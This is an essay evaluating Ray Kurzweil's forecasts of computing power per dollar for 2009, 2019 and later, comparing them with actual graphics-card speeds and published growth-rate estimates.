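Kurzweil's own text supports both readings. The endnote takes an ordinary 1998 computer as one starting point, which suggests comparing it with an ordinary computer of 2009. It also starts from a set of neural chips priced on their own, which fits the looser reading. In his review, Kurzweil argues that "personal computers" should include every device that serves an individual, including phones and music players. This definition helps him with the predictions about clothing and jewelry, and it allows the PlayStation 3 to count. But it would hurt his case if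 the forecast were about typical devices, because most phones and music players were far slower than a desktop.

"Can perform" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the hardware's peak speed, the forecast came true in the summer of 2008. If it means that a well-written program could sustain a trillion operations per second, no single card within the budget could do that until the HD 5870 arrived in September 2009. If it means that the computer ran at that speed during everyday use, the forecast was false. Kurzweil more or less concedes this last point, because the same chapter predicts that most computing in 2009 would still be sequential, with only limited parallel processing, and he marked that prediction "Correct" as well. The two verdicts are compatible only if "can" refers to what the machine could do at its best.

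### Was it only Moore's law?

Rennie raises a different kind of objection, that Kurzweil's clearest successes "often lack originality or profundity". Luu similarly calls the handful of predictions he scored as correct boring. He argues that a forecaster might deserve credit for a low score if every guess were bold, but not if the correct guesses are safe and the bold ones are all wrong. Neither critic applies this objection specifically to the $1,000 computer, but it is an obvious example, since people in 1999 already expected computers to get faster.

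Armstrong told his volunteers to judge only whether a prediction was accurate, not how obvious it seemed. "Computers will get faster" would count as true. He warned them that many things seem obvious only in hindsight. The grading rule is sensible because an easy prediction can still be true, but it doesn't settle how much credit the forecaster should get.

In his review, Kurzweil calls it a misconception to equate his trend with Moore's law, which he regards as only the fifth in a series of technologies that have sustained the same growth since the 1890 census. The distinction may matter for forecasts that extend beyond the silicon chip, but it makes little difference for 1998 to 2009. Silicon chips were in use throughout that period, and his own physical argument for yearly doubling rested on Moore's law.

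A better test of difficulty is to compare the forecast with a rival forecast. One commenter on *Disappointment in the Future* asked for this comparison, and for a probability for each prediction, which Kurzweil never gave. The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every eighteen months, can serve as the rival. Applied to Kurzweil's ordinary 1998 computer, it gives about 24 billion instructions per second in 2009, less than a tenth of the 300 billion he projected. His forecast therefore went well beyond the conventional expectation.

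The conventional expectation was very accurate for the ordinary computer, matching the Core 2 Duo E8400's test score. Kurzweil's higher forecast came true only in machines with a fast graphics card. He deserves some credit for that because he had argued that highly parallel hardware would pull ahead of conventional processors, although he expected that hardware to be neural chips.

Graders may also count the same success more than once. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that a forecaster can turn Moore's law into one prediction or into many, about laptops, supercomputers and so on, which will tend to succeed or fail together. For example, Kurzweil's next sentence in the chapter predicts that supercomputers will reach 20 million billion calculations per second. He got that figure by multiplying the trillion by 20,000, his estimate of how much faster the top machines were.

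Kurzweil marked his supercomputer prediction "Essentially correct", although the machine he cites in his review, IBM's RoadRunner, ran at a little over one million billion operations per second, about a twentieth of the forecast speed. He gave it that grade because IBM was building a machine called Sequoia that would reach the full speed. IBM planned to put Sequoia into operation in 2012, a year after his own cut-off for that grade.

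## Did computing per dollar keep to his curve after 2009?

A single year can't show whether growth followed Kurzweil's curve, because slower curves can pass through the same point. The years after 2009 are therefore a much stricter test of his method. Starting from the computer with a Radeon HD 5870 that a buyer could put together in 2009, speed per dollar would have risen about a thousandfold by 2019 if it had doubled every year, but only 16-fold if it had doubled every two and a half years.

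### The brain on a desktop

Kurzweil's next milestone was a computer as fast as the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. In chapter 6 of the book, he expects a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by around 2020, and the contents page gives 2019 for the same price. But the chapter on 2019 describes a $4,000 device, in 1999 dollars. In his endnote, he starts from the same 1997 neural chips as in the 2009 forecast, which performed 2 billion connection calculations per second for $2,000. Twenty-two doublings raise that to about 8 million billion for $2,000 in 2019, so $4,000 buys about 16 million billion.

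The $1,000 version seems to contain a slip. Kurzweil starts with the same $2,000 of chips and doubles their speed 23 times to reach about 17 million billion calculations per second in 2020, but he gives this as the speed of a $1,000 computer. By his own figures, $1,000 would buy half that speed.

Price-performance would have had to double about every nine months to get from a trillion calculations per second in 2009 to 20 million billion in 2020. Doubling yearly gives only 2 million billion, a tenth as much. Most of the gap arises because Kurzweil's 2009 figure assumed that only a quarter of the computing was neural, while he expected most of it to be neural by 2020. That change accounts for a factor of four, the slip for a factor of two, and rounding for the rest. The fairest comparison is therefore with his projection for neural chips alone, which does double yearly.

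He gave ordinary personal computers until 2025, since general-purpose calculations cost more than neural ones.

### What $1,000 bought in 2019 and 2025

Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1999 was equivalent to about $1,535 in 2019 and $1,930 in 2025. In 2019 that could be just enough for a computer with Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, which had a list price of $999 ($651 in 1999 dollars), although many shops charged more. In 2025 it was enough for one with the RTX 5080, which also launched at $999 (about $517 in 1999 dollars) and was still on sale in 2026. The faster RTX 5090 cost $1,999, which was more than the budget for the entire computer.

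The table gives peak speeds for a computer within the budget, in trillions of neural-connection calculations per second, counting each calculation as two operations. The last two columns give Kurzweil's projections for $1,000, one based on the neural chips in the 1999 book and one on the formula he published in 2001.

| Year | Graphics card | Single precision | 8-bit | Neural chips (1999) | Formula (2001) |
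|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Radeon HD 5870 | 1.4 | – | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | GeForce RTX 2080 Ti | 6.7 | 108 | 4,200 | 550 |
| 2025 | GeForce RTX 5080 | 28 | 225 | 270,000 | 50,000 |

The brain figure is 20,000 in these units. In single precision, the 2019 computer fell short of it by a factor of 3,000, which is equivalent to between eleven and twelve years of growth at Kurzweil's yearly doubling. The 2025 computer fell short by a factor of about 700 and also missed the later deadline for ordinary computers. Even if each floating-point operation counts as a whole calculation, its 56 teraflops are about 1/350 of what he expected.

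Single precision is a harsh standard, though. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit speeds but notes that AI training typically uses less precise, faster arithmetic. Kurzweil estimated that the brain needs a million billion bits to store 100 trillion connection strengths, or ten bits per connection, so 8-bit arithmetic is arguably the closest match to his neural-connection calculation. He also correctly expected computers to be optimised for such calculations by 2020. Since 2018, Nvidia's gaming cards have had separate circuits for multiplying small matrices in low precision, and matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation.

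With 8-bit numbers, the 2019 shortfall drops from a factor of 3,000 to about 190, or seven and a half years at his rate. With 4-bit numbers, the least precise the card supports, it drops to 93. For 2025, the shortfall is 89 with 8-bit numbers and 44 with 4-bit numbers. Lowering precision helps a lot, but designers can't keep doing it for long, because a number must have at least one bit. 8-bit speed only doubled between the 2019 and 2025 cards.

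The $4,000 forecast came closer. That sum was worth about $6,140 in 2019, enough for a machine with five RTX 2080 Ti cards at list price. Such a machine would still have fallen short of the brain figure by a factor of about 600 in single precision and 37 with 8-bit numbers.

As in 2009, memory speed sets a much lower limit when a network handles one input at a time. The RTX 2080 Ti reads 616 gigabytes per second, enough to fetch 1.2 trillion 4-bit connection strengths, and the RTX 5080 reads 960 gigabytes per second, enough for 1.9 trillion. By that measure, the 2019 card could already perform the trillion calculations per second that Kurzweil had forecast for 2009, but only for a network that fits in its memory. Even the RTX 5080's 16 gigabytes hold only 32 billion connections, while he credits the brain with 100 trillion.

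### Measured growth rates

Larger datasets also show growth well below yearly doubling. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, analysed 470 graphics chips and found that single-precision speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the chips that machine-learning researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years.

Most earlier estimates were slower still. In 2019 AI Impacts, another research group, estimated that the price of single-precision speed was falling tenfold about every 17 years, so speed per dollar was doubling roughly every five. Estimates vary this much partly because peak speeds depend on chip design. Speed per inflation-adjusted dollar doubled about every 4.3 years from the Radeon HD 5870 to the RTX 5080, but about every three years if the comparison starts with Nvidia's GTX 280, which had a much lower advertised peak for its price.

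A newer analysis, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, covers the AI chips that companies bought for data centres from 2023 to 2025. It weights each chip by spending and multiplies its operations per second by the number of bits each operation uses, so switching to numbers with fewer bits does not by itself count as an improvement. Performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes yearly doubling.

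The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second period alone would suggest that Kurzweil's rate had held. His own evidence for yearly doubling was similarly limited, since it came from a few personal computers of the 1990s.

In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus compared machines with one another and with people calculating by hand. He estimated that computing power per dollar, after inflation, grew about 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, or doubled every 19 months. He found little improvement before the Second World War, whereas Kurzweil saw a doubling every three years from 1910.

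These rates may look similar, but they lead to very different results over the eleven years from 2009 to 2020:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in eleven years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's assumption | 1 year | 2,048-fold |
| Nordhaus, 1940–2001 | 1.6 years | 124-fold |
| Epoch AI, data-centre chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 89-fold |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 2.07 years | 40-fold |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.46 years | 22-fold |
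| AI Impacts, single precision | about 5 years | about 4-fold |

Speed alone has grown faster than speed per dollar. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled in speed every 1.69 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.44 years in 16-bit. But the chips also became more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar over roughly nine years, whereas yearly doubling would have produced a 512-fold gain.

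If single-precision speed per dollar keeps doubling every 2.46 years, a $1,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) will reach Kurzweil's brain figure in the late 2040s. With 8-bit arithmetic, it would reach that figure in the early 2040s, about twenty years later than he forecast.

### Why yearly doubling failed

Kurzweil reasoned that every two years a chip would hold twice as many parts, each running twice as fast. The HD 5870 graphics card had 1,600 arithmetic units running at 850 MHz, and the RTX 5080, released fifteen years later, has 10,752 running at about 2.6 GHz. The number of units rose 6.7-fold and the clock speed threefold, which together account for the 21-fold rise in peak speed. On Kurzweil's reasoning, the number of units and the clock speed should each have risen about 200-fold.

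Clock speeds stalled because of heat. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. This pattern broke down in the mid-2000s. Luu argues that Kurzweil should have foreseen the breakdown, since engineers widely expected it and undergraduate courses covered it at the time. He adds that chip companies were temporarily beating the industry's official roadmap, which made progress look faster than exponential, though specialists knew it wouldn't last. Luu is partly relying on his memory, but his explanation fits what happened to the hardware. It also shows a weakness in Kurzweil's method: he relied more on the shape of a curve than on the engineering behind it.

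Kurzweil expected conventional chips to reach their limits by 2020 and a new technology to replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. He predicted that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a prevalent form of circuitry in 2019. No such replacement arrived, and the RTX 5080 is still a silicon chip.

### Kurzweil's later charts

Kurzweil has continued to defend the curve. In the 2010 review on The Kurzweil Library, he calls the growth of computing per dollar "perfectly smooth" and "doubly exponential", and he presents his graphs as predictions in themselves. The updated chart stops at 2008, so it can't show whether the trend continued over the following decade. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post by the investor Steve Jurvetson, includes a version of the chart that he later extended to 2016. Jurvetson also sees a double exponential, and he calls the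 chart perhaps the most important in the technology business.

A large recent shortfall can also be hard to see on charts with this scale, because a machine ten times slower than the trend appears only one step below the line.

Kurzweil's own formula had already pushed back the date when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he had put at 20 million billion calculations per second, from 2020 to late 2023. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he halved the requirement to 10 million billion, which brings the date forward by less than a year. He used that figure only for reproducing what each brain region does, and estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take a thousand times more computation.

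Hardware stayed close to this slower curve for a while. The HD 5870 was above it in 2009, and the RTX 2080 Ti, using 8-bit numbers, was below it by a factor of five in 2019. By 2025 the gap was more than 200-fold, because growth in the formula keeps accelerating.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil starts the chart in 1939 with a relay computer by the German engineer Konrad Zuse and ends it in 2023 with Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip that he credits with about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. His figures imply a doubling about every 19 months over that period, which matches Nordhaus's average and is much slower than yearly doubling. The TPU figure is about one forty-fifth of what his 2001 formula gives for 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Google also rents the chip out through its cloud service, whereas the original forecast concerned a computer that a person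 could buy for $1,000.

### Disputes over the data

Ilkka Tuomi doubted the curve before the later data came in. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he argued that people had stretched an observation about the cost of making chips into a law about processor speed and even social change, and that the popular versions of Moore's law did not fit the evidence. In a 2003 paper on Kurzweil's claims, he disputed the historical data and the acceleration Kurzweil found in them.

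Béla Nagy and colleagues (2011) gave Kurzweil some support when they examined long records of computing, data storage and communication and found that growth had been faster than exponential over the long run. But after 2009, speed per dollar grew more slowly than Nordhaus's average for the twentieth century.

Luu also criticises Kurzweil's curve fitting. He describes a graph of computer cost or transistor size with many points from the silicon era and a single much older one, joined by what looks like a cubic. Such a curve bends upward at the end largely because the one old point pulls down the beginning. The objection is sound, but his description doesn't match the chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which shows calculations per second per $1,000, has a fourth-order curve, and includes 31 machines from before the integrated circuit. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 relied on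 constant yearly doubling, which did not hold, rather than on the fitted curve.

Armstrong repeated his volunteer study in 2020 with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers rated them much lower than the 2009 predictions. Luu reports that 12 percent of the assessments were "true", compared with 27 percent in the earlier study. Luu prefers to average the grades for each prediction, which gives only three that round to "true" and 32 that are clearly false.

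Luu graded the $4,000 computer "Undefined", for the same reason as the $1,000 one. The missing definition matters less here, because the 2019 machine with five graphics cards fell short by a factor of more than 18 even at its peak 4-bit speed.
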